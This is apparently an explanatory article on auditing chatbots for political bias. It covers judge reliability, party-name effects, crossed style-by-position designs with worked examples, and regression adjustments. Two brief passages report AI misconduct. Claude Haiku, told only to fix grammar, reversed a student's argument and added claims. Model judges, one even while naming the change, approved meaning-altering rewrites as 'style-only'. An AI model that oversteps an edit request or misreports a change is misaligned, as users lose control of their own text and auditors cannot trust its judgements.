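Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, compared with 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Anthropic reported 99 per cent for three more models in October, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site.

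The site also ran its own 36 pairs through two of those models, with a judge from another company. The models passed 34 to 36 of the pairs. A result of 34 out of 36 is consistent with a true rate from about 82 to 98 per cent, so the test is too small to confirm or contradict the 99 per cent figure. Scores this high are also hard to compare, because the difference between 98 and 99 per cent is only about 14 of 1,350 pairs, and Anthropic warns that results can vary between runs by more than the stated margins of error.

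### What the criteria measure

Neither company's rubric separates position from style completely, but some criteria come closer than others.

| Criterion | Mainly measures | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation (OpenAI) | Tone | Disagreement with the user's position |
| User escalation (OpenAI) | Tone | Agreement with the user's position |
| Personal political expression (OpenAI) | Position | Whether the model says "I think" or attributes the view |
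| Asymmetric coverage (OpenAI) | Emphasis | One side having more evidence |
| Political refusals (OpenAI) | Refusal | The judge's view of what justifies refusing |
| Even-handedness (Anthropic) | Emphasis | Refusals and the quality of the writing |
| Opposing perspectives (Anthropic) | Emphasis | Hedging words such as "however" |
| Refusals (Anthropic) | Refusal | Little else |

No criterion records which side an answer favours. Personal political expression comes closest, but it penalises opinions from either side and depends on phrasing. "I think Congress should pass the wealth tax" clearly violates that criterion, while "Many economists think Congress should pass the wealth tax" might not, although some readers would take the same advice from both.

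A single total loses even more information. Suppose the final score were the average of the scores for the five kinds of bias. A model that scored 0.5 for personal opinions and 0 for everything else would get 0.1, and so would a model that scored 0.5 only for dismissing users' views. As with readers' slant ratings, a developer could not work out from the total what to change. OpenAI does publish results for each kind of bias, in which personal opinions, uneven coverage and escalation were the most common problems. But a score from 0 to 1 doesn't show which side a model favours, so a model that always favoured the left could get the same total as one that favoured each side half the time.

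Overall percentages for refusals and opposing perspectives can also hide unequal treatment. Mythos 5.1's refusal rate of 2.1 per cent is about 57 of the 2,700 answers. If all 57 refusals affected one side, that side's rate would be 4.2 per cent and the other's would be zero. A model that added caveats to every conservative essay and no liberal ones would score 50 per cent for opposing perspectives, as would a model that added them to half the essays on each side. The even-handedness score might reveal the difference, but reporting both percentages by side would show it directly.

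Totals can also hide which kinds of request a model handles less fairly. The Anthropic card attributes Mythos 5.1's improvement, from 94.9 to 98.3 per cent, to fairer treatment of two kinds of request: humorous stories that argue a political position and attempts to persuade the user.

A chatbot can also score high on even-handedness and still take a definite position. For example, it could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, then recommend the tax when asked an open question.

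### Agreement between judges

Anthropic checked its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade some of the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with it 92 per cent of the time about whether a pair of answers was even-handed. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed only 85 per cent of the time.

The 92 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs pass. The six models' even-handedness scores average 89.5 per cent. Two judges who each passed that share of pairs at random would agree on:

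0.895² + 0.105² = 81 per cent

GPT-5 and Claude agreed more than that, so they were responding to some of the same things. They differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. In those cases, GPT-5 seems to have mistaken a neutral tone for equal treatment.

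### Party names change the labels

A judge's labels can also depend on who appears to be speaking. In 2024, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* took the party-label experiment done on human coders and repeated it with four language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1). The models labelled 200 Austrian manifesto statements about immigration as positive, neutral or negative. They saw each statement without a party name and with each of four party names added. For example, "We stand for" became "We Greens stand for".

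| Party named | Change in "positive" labels | Change in "negative" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The name of the centre-right People's Party had a smaller effect, also towards "negative". The rest of each statement stayed the same, so the party name must have caused these changes.

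*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* concludes that party names affect models more than they affect people. For a typical statement, it estimates that naming the Greens raised the chance of a positive label by 46 percentage points for models and 22 for humans. These estimates probably overstate the difference, since the models' average change across all the statements was only 13.9 points. The reanalysis of the human data found that naming the Freedom Party made coders more likely to choose "negative", as one would expect, and did not find the surprising opposite effect described earlier.

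The Llama models gave almost identical labels each time they repeated the task, but agreement between Llama 3.1 and the human coders was only 0.56 (Krippendorff's alpha). A judge's consistency across repeated runs therefore does not show that its labels are correct.

These models are old, and newer judges may be less sensitive to party names. An auditor can test this by adding random party names to a sample of answers and rescoring the answers. Removing party names is harder with chatbot answers than with manifestos, because an answer that explains which parties support a wealth tax has to name them.

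### Neutral news that looks left-wing

A judge may misplace the political centre even without party names. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 26 models labelled about 1,000 news articles on a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). On average, they placed articles 0.26 points too far to the left, and they often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning.

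| Reference label | Models chose exactly this label | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 19.2% | 1.30 points |
| Left | 42.4% | 1.00 points |
| Centre | 47.6% | 0.69 points |
| Right | 25.5% | 1.60 points |
| Far right | 2.1% | 1.88 points |

The models that Sakhawat and colleagues describe as having a blind spot for far-right content may instead have avoided both ends of the scale equally while placing everything slightly too far left. That would be enough to make exact far-right labels much rarer than far-left ones. The average errors fit this explanation. A far-left article, at −3, can only be placed too far right, so an average error of 1.30 means an average placement of −1.70. By the same reasoning, an average error of 1.88 for far-right articles, at +3, means an average placement of +1.12. These two placements are each 1.41 points from their midpoint of −0.29, which is close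 to the models' overall shift of −0.26.

Some of the judgments counted as errors may be correct. The reference labels came from Ground News, which relies on ratings of news outlets, and the models saw only each article's headline and opening paragraph. If a far-right outlet publishes an ordinary report about a storm, a judge that calls the report neutral is right about the text.

A constant shift of this kind would cancel out in a comparison between two chatbots, but it would matter if the auditor treated zero as neutral. The models' own economic positions on political questionnaires did not predict their errors on economic news, so choosing a judge that scores as centrist might not help.

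Tone and quotations may cause some of a judge's mistakes. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model labels on headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict. GPT-5's agreement with the human labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.34 without definitions of the categories and higher with them. The three human annotators agreed with each other at 0.65 to 0.68. Banik and colleagues found that models relied too much on whether words were positive or negative, and had trouble distinguishing a quoted speaker's view from the writer's. A judge with this weakness could mark down a chatbot for accurately quoting an angry supporter of the wealth tax.

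### Model judges and the public

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that language models' grades of political bias often differ from how Americans see the same text. Hall does not say how large the gap is, but Grok may be an example. Claude judged Grok 4 even-handed on 96 per cent of paired requests from both political sides, while people in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey saw a stronger left-wing slant in Grok than in the other major models. Both results can be true because the survey used open questions instead, but an auditor who had only one result would get a very different impression of the model from an auditor who had only the other.

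Hall opposes companies grading their own models partly because a model may miss biases that it shares. GPT-5 gave broadly similar grades, which makes it less likely that Claude simply favoured Claude. The agreement is weaker evidence against a bias common to both judges, because they may have learned similar assumptions from similar text.

The public may also dislike a tone that scores well on a rubric. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall suggests that people might see bias in a model with a "just the facts" tone. A judge told to look for loaded language would probably score that tone well. Auditors who care about public trust should therefore have people rate a sample of the answers and report where those ratings differ from the judge's.

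### Teaching a classifier about theme and tone

Training a classifier to recognise topic and tone might help it avoid confusing them with political lean. Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, tested this with RoBERTa, the language model used in the classifier trained on Trump's speeches. They continued its training on 339,215 news articles, during which every version learned to fill in missing words and to place articles from the same political side close together. For the second task, the training compared an article with one from its own side and one from the other side:

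Loss = distance to own side − distance to other side + 1, or 0 if the result is negative

If the distances are 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5 and training adjusts the model to reduce it. If they are 2 and 4, the loss is 0 because the two sides are already far enough apart.

Some versions also learned to predict an article's themes from a list of 2,000, its overall positive or negative tone, or both. Chatterjee and Bauer then trained and tested each version on several political tasks. The bias tasks used the news articles in which Fan and colleagues had marked slanted wording and slanted facts. The scores are F1, in per cent:

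| Task | No extra training | Theme | Tone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology of tweets | 50.1 | 50.1 | 51.1 | 50.9 |
| Ideology, unfamiliar issues | 28.1 | 27.6 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Slanted wording | 26.8 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| Slanted facts | 45.6 | 44.1 | 45.5 | 42.1 |
| Stance, familiar targets | 70.3 | 58.4 | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| Stance, unfamiliar target | 34.5 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 30.8 |

No version was best at everything, and none of the improvements was statistically distinguishable from zero. The only clear difference was that the version trained on both theme and tone scored 3.5 points lower on slanted facts.

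The extra training changed which mistakes the classifier made. Trained with both theme and tone, it missed 36.9 per cent of the slanted wording in the *New York Times*, down from 52.7 per cent. For Fox News the share fell only from 51.6 to 45.4 per cent, so the extra training would have changed a comparison of the two outlets. On stance, the same version mistook support for opposition less often (24.1 per cent, down from 29.3) but mistook opposition for support more often (15.2 per cent, up from 12.8). These results may not replicate, because they are a few of many comparisons and each version had only one round of training on the news articles.

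Training on theme and tone therefore did not reliably help. But the experiment is a limited test of separating style from position. A theme such as taxation is a topic, not a position, and the tone score does not show who the negative words are about. The classifier could also combine everything it had learned when making a prediction, so these results do not count against scoring position and tone separately.

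### Can simple word patterns explain a judge's lean?

Some judges influence how chatbots behave. A reward model scores possible answers during training, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model scores one side's style higher, it could push the chatbot towards that side without any political instruction.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, which GPT-3.5 had written with instructions to keep style and length as similar as possible.

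The reward models gave left-leaning statements higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training data. Their preference varied by issue, however, and they favoured left-leaning statements on climate and labour unions, for example, but right-leaning ones on taxes.

Style could produce a political lean by accident. Suppose false statements in the training data contain "not" more often than true ones. A reward model might learn to give a lower score to any statement containing "not". If right-leaning statements also contained it more often, the model would give them lower scores regardless of their political position.

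To check whether simple features of the wording could explain the reward models' political lean, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model on the same data. This trigram model uses only short word sequences, so it can learn to give text containing "not" a lower score but has little ability to understand an argument. If it showed the same lean, the wording could be responsible.

It did so on only one of the four datasets, a collection of basic facts and falsehoods that language models had written. On the other three, which covered science, facts from Wikipedia and common misconceptions, its results were not clearly related to the reward models' lean. Fulay and colleagues conclude that style does not explain most of the bias, and that the source of the bias remains unknown.

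This is good evidence against an explanation based on a few common words. It does not rule out sarcasm, confidence or other stylistic features that span a whole sentence. A match would not have proved that style was responsible either, because short phrases such as "raise taxes" also express positions.

Auditors can run the same check on a model judge by training a trigram model to predict its scores. This tests whether short phrases alone are enough to reproduce the scores, whereas label shuffling tests whether a classifier depends on having the right labels. If the trigram model reproduces the judge's lean, the auditor should look at which phrases contribute most to the predictions. A judge whose scores depend on "rigged" and "insiders" is probably responding to populist style, while one whose scores depend on "raise taxes" may be responding to position.

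## Tests that vary style and position separately

A trigram model can show which phrases correlate with a judge's scores, but not whether the judge reacted to a phrase or to the position that usually comes with it, because ordinary chatbot answers contain both. Auditors can separate the two effects with a crossed design, a set of texts in which every position appears in every style. The smallest useful version is the four passages on the wealth tax, which argue for and against it in plain and in people-versus-elite language.

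### Writing the texts and collecting ratings

The auditor picks a set of issues and writes four texts on each, presenting the left-wing and right-wing positions in both plain and populist language. The two versions of a position should recommend the same thing equally firmly and be about equally long. After checking this, the auditor removes any party names and asks raters to score the texts from −3 (left) to +3 (right). Each rater should see only one text per issue, chosen at random, because someone who read the plain and populist versions side by side would quickly work out what the test was about.

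Each combination of style and position needs more than one text, because texts in the same style can differ widely in their effect. *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) crossed 14 types of argument, including populist appeals, with both sides of 12 British policy issues. The 3,317 participants compared pairs of the resulting 336 texts, many of them adapted from parliamentary debates, and judged which was more persuasive. Populist appeals ranked fourth from the bottom on average, but persuasiveness varied much more among texts of the same type than between types. For example, comparisons with other countries were among both the most and the least persuasive arguments, depending on the issue.

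Ratings of political lean probably depend on the individual text too. Suppose that the average ratings of texts with the same position and style have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With one text per combination, the estimated effect of style has a standard error of about 0.6, however many people rate the texts. With 12 texts per combination, the standard error falls to about 0.6 ÷ √12 = 0.17.

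If model judges do the rating, the choice of judge is another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges score the safety of chatbot answers under several wordings of the instructions. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the uncertainty in the average score, and differences in wording for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three judges and three wordings, rather than one of each, cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much cut it by only another 5 per cent. Political ratings may behave differently, so an auditor should run a small pilot with several judges before deciding where to spend money.

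### When populist language makes every text look more right-wing

Suppose the average ratings come out like this:

| Table A | Plain | Populist |
|---|---|---|
| Left position | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Right position | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The effect of position is the average of the right-wing row minus the average of the left-wing row:

(1.0 + 1.8) ÷ 2 − (−1.2 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 2.2

The effect of style is the average of the populist column minus the average of the plain column:

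(−0.4 + 1.8) ÷ 2 − (−1.2 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0.8

The interaction shows whether style affects the two sides differently. It is the effect of style on right-wing texts minus its effect on left-wing texts:

(1.8 − 1.0) − (−0.4 + 1.2) = 0

Raters in this example respond mostly to position, but populist language moves every text 0.8 points to the right. An auditor who relied on their ratings could get a model badly wrong. A plain-spoken model that took each side equally often would average −0.1. A model that always used populist language would get the same average if it took the left-wing position in 86 per cent of its answers:

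0.86 × (−0.4) + 0.14 × 1.8 = −0.1

The auditor would report that two models with very different positions had the same lean.

Because style and position don't interact, the auditor can subtract 0.8 from the rating of every populist answer, whichever side it takes. The second model's average then becomes −0.9, which is what a plain-spoken model with the same positions would get. The uncorrected ratings are still the right ones to report if the auditor wants to know how biased the public thinks a model is.

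### When it makes both sides look more extreme

Now change one number, so that the left-wing populist texts average −2.0:

| Table B | Plain | Populist |
|---|---|---|
| Left position | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Right position | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The average effect of style is now zero, since both columns average −0.1, but populist language still moved every text by 0.8 points, to the left for left-wing positions and to the right for right-wing ones. An auditor who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that raters ignored populist language. The interaction is 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6, so the gap between the two positions grows from 2.2 points in plain language to 3.8 in populist language.

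With this pattern, a model that takes both sides equally often gets the right average if it uses the same style for both. A model with a real lean looks more partisan than it is when it uses populist language. If 75 per cent of its answers take the left-wing position, it averages −0.65 in plain language and −1.05 in populist language. A balanced model can also appear to lean if its style differs by side. For example, if it used populist language only for left-wing positions, it would average (−2.0 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = −0.5.

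Subtracting a constant would not fix these errors, because the correction has to point in opposite directions for the two sides. The auditor can add 0.8 to left-wing populist answers and subtract 0.8 from right-wing ones, which requires a separate label for each answer's position. For a model that always uses populist language, the auditor can instead shrink the average's distance from the midpoint of −0.1 by the ratio of the two gaps:

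−0.1 + (−1.05 + 0.1) × 2.2 ÷ 3.8 = −0.65

This recovers the plain-language average without labels for individual answers.

Real ratings may combine the two patterns, so an auditor should always estimate the interaction. This takes more data than estimating the average effect of style, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large. In the earlier example with 12 texts per combination, it would be about 0.35, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 1.6 but could easily miss one of 0.5.

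### Checking that a rewrite keeps the position

Both corrections depend on the plain and populist versions taking the same position. Writing hundreds of matched texts by hand is slow, so auditors often ask a language model to do the rewriting. Models tend to change more than the instructions allow.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models to edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, reversed the comparison and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps" and added that the country would have to wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. When the researchers asked for general improvements, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60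 per cent and used more emotional words, both positive and negative. Populist framing depends heavily on "we" and "they", so a model that edits this way could weaken it without being asked to.

Tighter instructions may help. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) told a model to replace emotionally charged words in news articles with milder ones, make at most two changes per sentence, and keep the facts and the author's viewpoint. These limits suit a test of emotional tone but are too strict for a test of populist framing, which usually requires new claims, such as that insiders write the rules. For populist framing, the auditor should instead check that both versions make the same recommendation, equally firmly and with the same exceptions.

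Model judges can miss changes of this kind. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 short passages, for example from "roughly" to "exactly" or from "often" to "always". Four judges decided whether each altered passage was a "style-only" rewrite of the original. They then judged the same changes after one of them, Gemma, had reworded everything around the altered sentence.

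| Judge | Wrongly approved, rest unchanged | Wrongly approved, rest reworded | The same with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Rewording made every judge more likely to approve the change. DeepSeek approved one passage while mentioning a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in its explanation. The checklist, which told judges to look for changes in certainty, frequency and scope, prevented most of the errors.

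The rewording probably introduced other changes too, since a review of 24 reworded passages found possible extra shifts in 20. Those changes gave the judges more reasons to reject the passages, so their approvals are even less reassuring. The checklist's success is harder to interpret because Kaliutau did not test whether judges using it would also reject good rewrites. Its instructions were to reject any passage that added or dropped a claim, which would rule out nearly every populist version. An auditor would need a shorter checklist that covers only the recommendation.

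A judge that approves good rewrites may do so because it barely notices changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how often a judge keeps its verdict when an edit changes only the style and how often it changes its verdict when an edit changes the meaning. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second. When seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, they scored 94.5 and 31.9 per cent. They were better at noticing when an edit extended a claim to more cases than when it made the claim more certain. If this holds for politics, a judge might miss a rewrite that turns "Congress should consider the tax" into "Congress must pass the tax".

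People should therefore check at least a sample of the texts. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of how models judge research ideas, two annotators examined 320 pairs of originals and rewrites to see whether the differences were mainly stylistic. A political auditor could show the two versions of each text to different readers, ask each reader what the text recommends and how firmly, and discard any pair for which the answers differ.

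That still requires some judgement. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) counted a reworded exam question as equivalent if its correct answer stayed the same and it kept the information needed to find that answer. A question about whether to tax large fortunes has no answer key, so the auditor has to rely on readers agreeing that the two wordings are equivalent.

### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

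A rewriter may also make changes unrelated to position, such as fixing typos or tidying paragraphs. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) cancels many of these side effects by rewriting each text twice.

They tested the method on a reward model that scored film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel and nothing else. GPT-4o fixed the typos anyway. One review received these scores:

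| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero, because GPT-4o had fixed the typos in both.

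An auditor can have a model rewrite a plain answer in populist language, then rewrite the result in plain language again, and compare the ratings of the two rewrites. This isolates the effect of style if the side effects of rewriting are equally likely in both directions and only add to or subtract from the rating. But if the model makes the recommendation firmer whenever it writes in a populist voice and softens it again when it returns to plain language, the comparison will count the firmer recommendation as an effect of style. Rewriting twice can cancel out the effects of general editing habits, but the auditor still has to check that both rewrites take the same position.

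### Positions that don't fit every style

Some combinations of style and position are almost impossible to write. A proposal to let a panel of unelected experts set tax rates is easy to write in a plain style, but a populist version would have to praise the people while giving one of their powers to an elite. Blumenau and Lauderdale dropped personal stories and appeals to freedom from their experiment because they could not write them convincingly for every issue. Dropping an issue or a style is better than including a strained text that raters might mark down for being odd, but the results then apply only to issues on which both styles sound natural.

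Other positions have no neutral wording. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of research on rewriting text in a new style, describes political slant and content as "inextricably bound together". Some of that research avoids the problem by changing only the cues to a writer's party, for example in a message that thanks a member of Congress. This is harder when the message is about policy. A text on deportation needs a term for the people concerned, and both "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" suggest a side. The auditor can treat the term as a third factor and write each combination of position and style once with each term. This doubles the number of texts, but it separates the term's effect from that of populist framing.

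Generated examples can also bring in a host ideology. The prompts for *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* defined populism without reference to left or right, but asked for statements that "a populist party" in a named country might make. A model could easily have drawn on the policies of that country's real populist parties. In a crossed design, each prompt should specify position as well as style.

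### Rewording the question

Researchers have also tested whether wording changes the position that a model expresses. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used 239 policy statements from online guides that match voters with parties. They studied six kinds of rewrite, which would turn "Congress should tax large fortunes" into the following:

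| Rewrite | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Congress should not tax large fortunes. | Reversed |
| Opposite | Congress should exempt large fortunes from tax. | Reversed |
| Passive | Large fortunes should be taxed by Congress. | Kept |
| It-cleft | It is large fortunes that Congress should tax. | Kept |
| Wh-cleft | What Congress should tax is large fortunes. | Kept |
| Support verb | Congress should impose a tax on large fortunes. | Kept |

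Qwen3-8B wrote the four versions that keep the meaning, and the researchers checked them by hand. Not every change worked for every statement, and only 122 statements had a valid support-verb version.

Four small open models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, then rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers instructed the models to answer as a voter and had each one rate every version 30 times to separate the effect of wording from random variation.

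They split the variation in the ratings into differences between statements, differences between wordings of a statement, and differences between repeated answers to the same wording. For wording, they squared the change in the average rating for each statement, averaged the squares and halved the result. Doubling that number and taking its square root gives a typical shift in points. For it-clefts in the smaller Gemma model, the variance due to wording was 0.76:

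√(2 × 0.76) = 1.23 points

The next table shows the same conversion for all four rewrites that keep the meaning. The last row shows the typical difference between two statements on different issues.

| Typical difference, in points | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support verb | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Passive | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Wh-cleft | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
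| It-cleft | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Between statements | 2.1–2.3 | 1.6–1.7 | 1.3–1.4 | 1.0 |

The models' answers depended more on the issue than on the wording, but the wording mattered more than it should. Repeated answers to the same wording differed by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, so chance alone does not explain the shifts between wordings.

Squaring gives large shifts extra weight. If a rewrite moved one statement in ten by 3 points and left the rest unchanged, the typical shift would be 0.95 points, even though the average shift would be 0.3. The measure also ignores direction. Upward shifts on some statements and downward shifts on others could leave a model's overall lean unchanged, so these figures don't show that a sentence form pushes models to the left or right.

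Huang and colleagues also counted flips, in which a model clearly took the wrong side after a rewrite. A model that agrees with a statement should still agree with its passive version and should disagree with its negation. Flip rates for single rewrites reached 27 per cent in the smaller Gemma model and 14.3 per cent in the larger Qwen model. Rewrites that reverse the meaning caused more flips than the others, so the highest rates mostly show that small models handle negation badly. When they combined two rewrites that each keep the meaning, the rates were 6.8 to 16.7 per cent for the two smallest models and at most 3.1 per cent for the larger two.

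The larger models' low rates partly reflect their caution. The count includes a pair only if the model took a clear side on both versions, and the larger Gemma model did so on just over half of the statements. Models of this size are also well below the current frontier, but wording can still affect larger models. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing exam questions lowered accuracy by up to 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, averaged over six tests. Those tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about political answers.

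Some of the rewrites may have changed the meaning slightly. "It is large fortunes that Congress should tax" suggests that Congress should tax fortunes instead of something else, such as wages. A model that supports both taxes could reasonably agree less with that version. Of the four rewrites, it-clefts caused the largest shifts in every model, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Where the shift appears inside the model

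To find where in the models these shifts occur, Huang and colleagues used activation patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers ran a model on the original statement and saved its activations. They then ran it on the reworded statement, replaced one set of activations with the saved set, and checked whether the original rating came back:

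Restoration = 1 − distance from the original ratings after the swap ÷ distance before it

If a swap reduced the distance from 0.8 to 0.2, it would restore 75 per cent of the original response.

The most effective swaps replaced the full output of a middle or late layer at the last position in the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. Swapping only one component of a layer worked less well. The pattern was similar for rewrites that keep the meaning and those that reverse it.

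A layer's full output at that position contains most of what the model has computed about the statement, so it isn't surprising that replacing it restores the answer. The experiment shows where a swap is enough to undo the shift, but the wording may start to have an effect much earlier. The experiment also doesn't identify a part of the model that handles style separately from political position.

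The study varies the style of the question, while Tables A and B vary the style of the answer. The models replied with a single digit, so their answers had no style to measure. The study helps an auditor judge whether a questionnaire gives stable results, but it can't show how much populist language in a chatbot's answer would sway a rater. An auditor who wants to measure both effects can ask each question in plain and populist language, record the position of every answer, and use the crossed design to correct the ratings.

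### Adjusting for style with regression

Sometimes an auditor has only ratings of existing answers and can't rewrite them. Regression offers a statistical adjustment. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, provides a well-known example. Its original ranking gave each model a strength that predicted how often it would win. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style:

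Log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + style weight × style difference

For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers divided by their combined length. A 20-token gap is therefore 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (20 ÷ 1,020) but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens (20 ÷ 60). The regression also included the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

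A later version, described by Chen, Chiang and colleagues in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also adjusted for emojis and emotional tone. Longer answers may win because they contain better explanations, and the regression in both versions would then treat some of that quality as style.

The problem is worse for political lean, because style often indicates position. Suppose raters respond only to position, giving −1 to every answer for the wealth tax and +1 to every answer against it. Model X supports the tax in 80 per cent of its answers and Model Y in 20 per cent. Their average ratings are −0.6 and +0.6, a gap of 1.2 points that comes entirely from position.

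Now suppose that the phrase "fair share" appears in 90 per cent of the answers for the tax and 10 per cent of those against it. Raters pay no attention to the phrase. But a regression on the model and the phrase will find that answers containing it score 1.33 points lower, because the phrase stands in for support for the tax. It appears in 74 per cent of Model X's answers and 26 per cent of Model Y's, so the regression attributes part of the gap to style:

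1.33 × (0.74 − 0.26) = 0.64

The adjusted gap is 1.2 − 0.64 = 0.56 points, so the adjustment has removed more than half of a real difference in position. If the phrase appeared in every answer for the tax and in none against it, the adjusted gap would be zero, and the auditor would report no difference between two models with opposite leanings.

Labelling each answer's position and adding the label to the regression would reveal the mistake. The weight on "fair share" would fall to zero, since the phrase adds no predictive information once position is included. The labels have to come from people or judges who are not swayed by the phrase. If the ratings follow the pattern in Table B, the regression also needs a term for the combination of style and position.

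An auditor can estimate the style weight most safely from a crossed design, in which populist language is equally common on both sides. The weight estimated from these matched texts can then be applied to a model's ordinary answers, as with the 0.8 points in Table A. Within such a design, regression can still adjust for differences that the writer failed to match. Blumenau and Lauderdale used it to check seven features of their 336 texts, including readability and emotional language, and found that only length clearly affected how persuasive people found the arguments.

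## Telling a stable position from an adopted voice

Even a score corrected for style describes a model under only one set of prompts. Its answers might favour the other side if a different person asked, or if the same person asked in another language.

### What it means for a model to hold a position

An auditor can define a held position by behaviour, without deciding whether a model believes anything. A model holds a position on an issue if its answers favour the same side across wordings, askers, languages and tasks. The tasks should include some that don't ask for an opinion, such as listing ways to reduce a budget deficit. A model that always listed a wealth tax first and gave only its advantages would be favouring the tax.

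Suppose an auditor tests the wealth tax with two wordings, three askers (a progressive, a conservative and someone who states no politics), two languages and two tasks. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. A model that favours the tax in 22 of them and is neutral in the other two holds a position. If it favours the tax in 16 and opposes it in eight, its average score is:

(16 − 8) ÷ 24 = +0.33

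If all eight answers against the tax went to the conservative asker, the model strongly favours whichever side the asker is likely to prefer, even though the overall result looks like mild support for the tax.

An adopted voice is a style that changes with the prompt while the model's positions on issues stay the same. For example, a model might recommend a wealth tax in both a briefing and a rally speech, but complain about "insiders" only in the speech. To test this, the auditor has to ask for a speech about the tax without saying which side to take.

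| Position | Voice | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Held position, habitual style | Backs the tax in populist language in every task |
| Stable | Changes | Held position, adopted voice | Backs the tax in every task, but sounds populist only in speeches |
| Changes | Stable | Habitual style, no held position | Always sounds populist, but backs the tax for progressives and attacks it for conservatives |
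| Changes | Changes | Both depend on the prompt | Calmly backs the tax for progressives and angrily attacks it for conservatives |

The diagnosis applies to one issue at a time, since a model could hold a position on the death penalty and none on taxes.

A model playing a role can adopt the role's voice while keeping something close to its own position. When Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as left-wing authoritarians, an average of 74 per cent of the economic answers pointed left, but only 48 per cent of the social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction, about the level expected by chance. These averages exclude the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B. In this role, Gemma 3 27B rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. It used the vocabulary of the left without taking the authoritarian position. The model may have carried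 over its usual position on punishment, or it may have treated support for rehabilitation as part of the role.

### Changing only who asks

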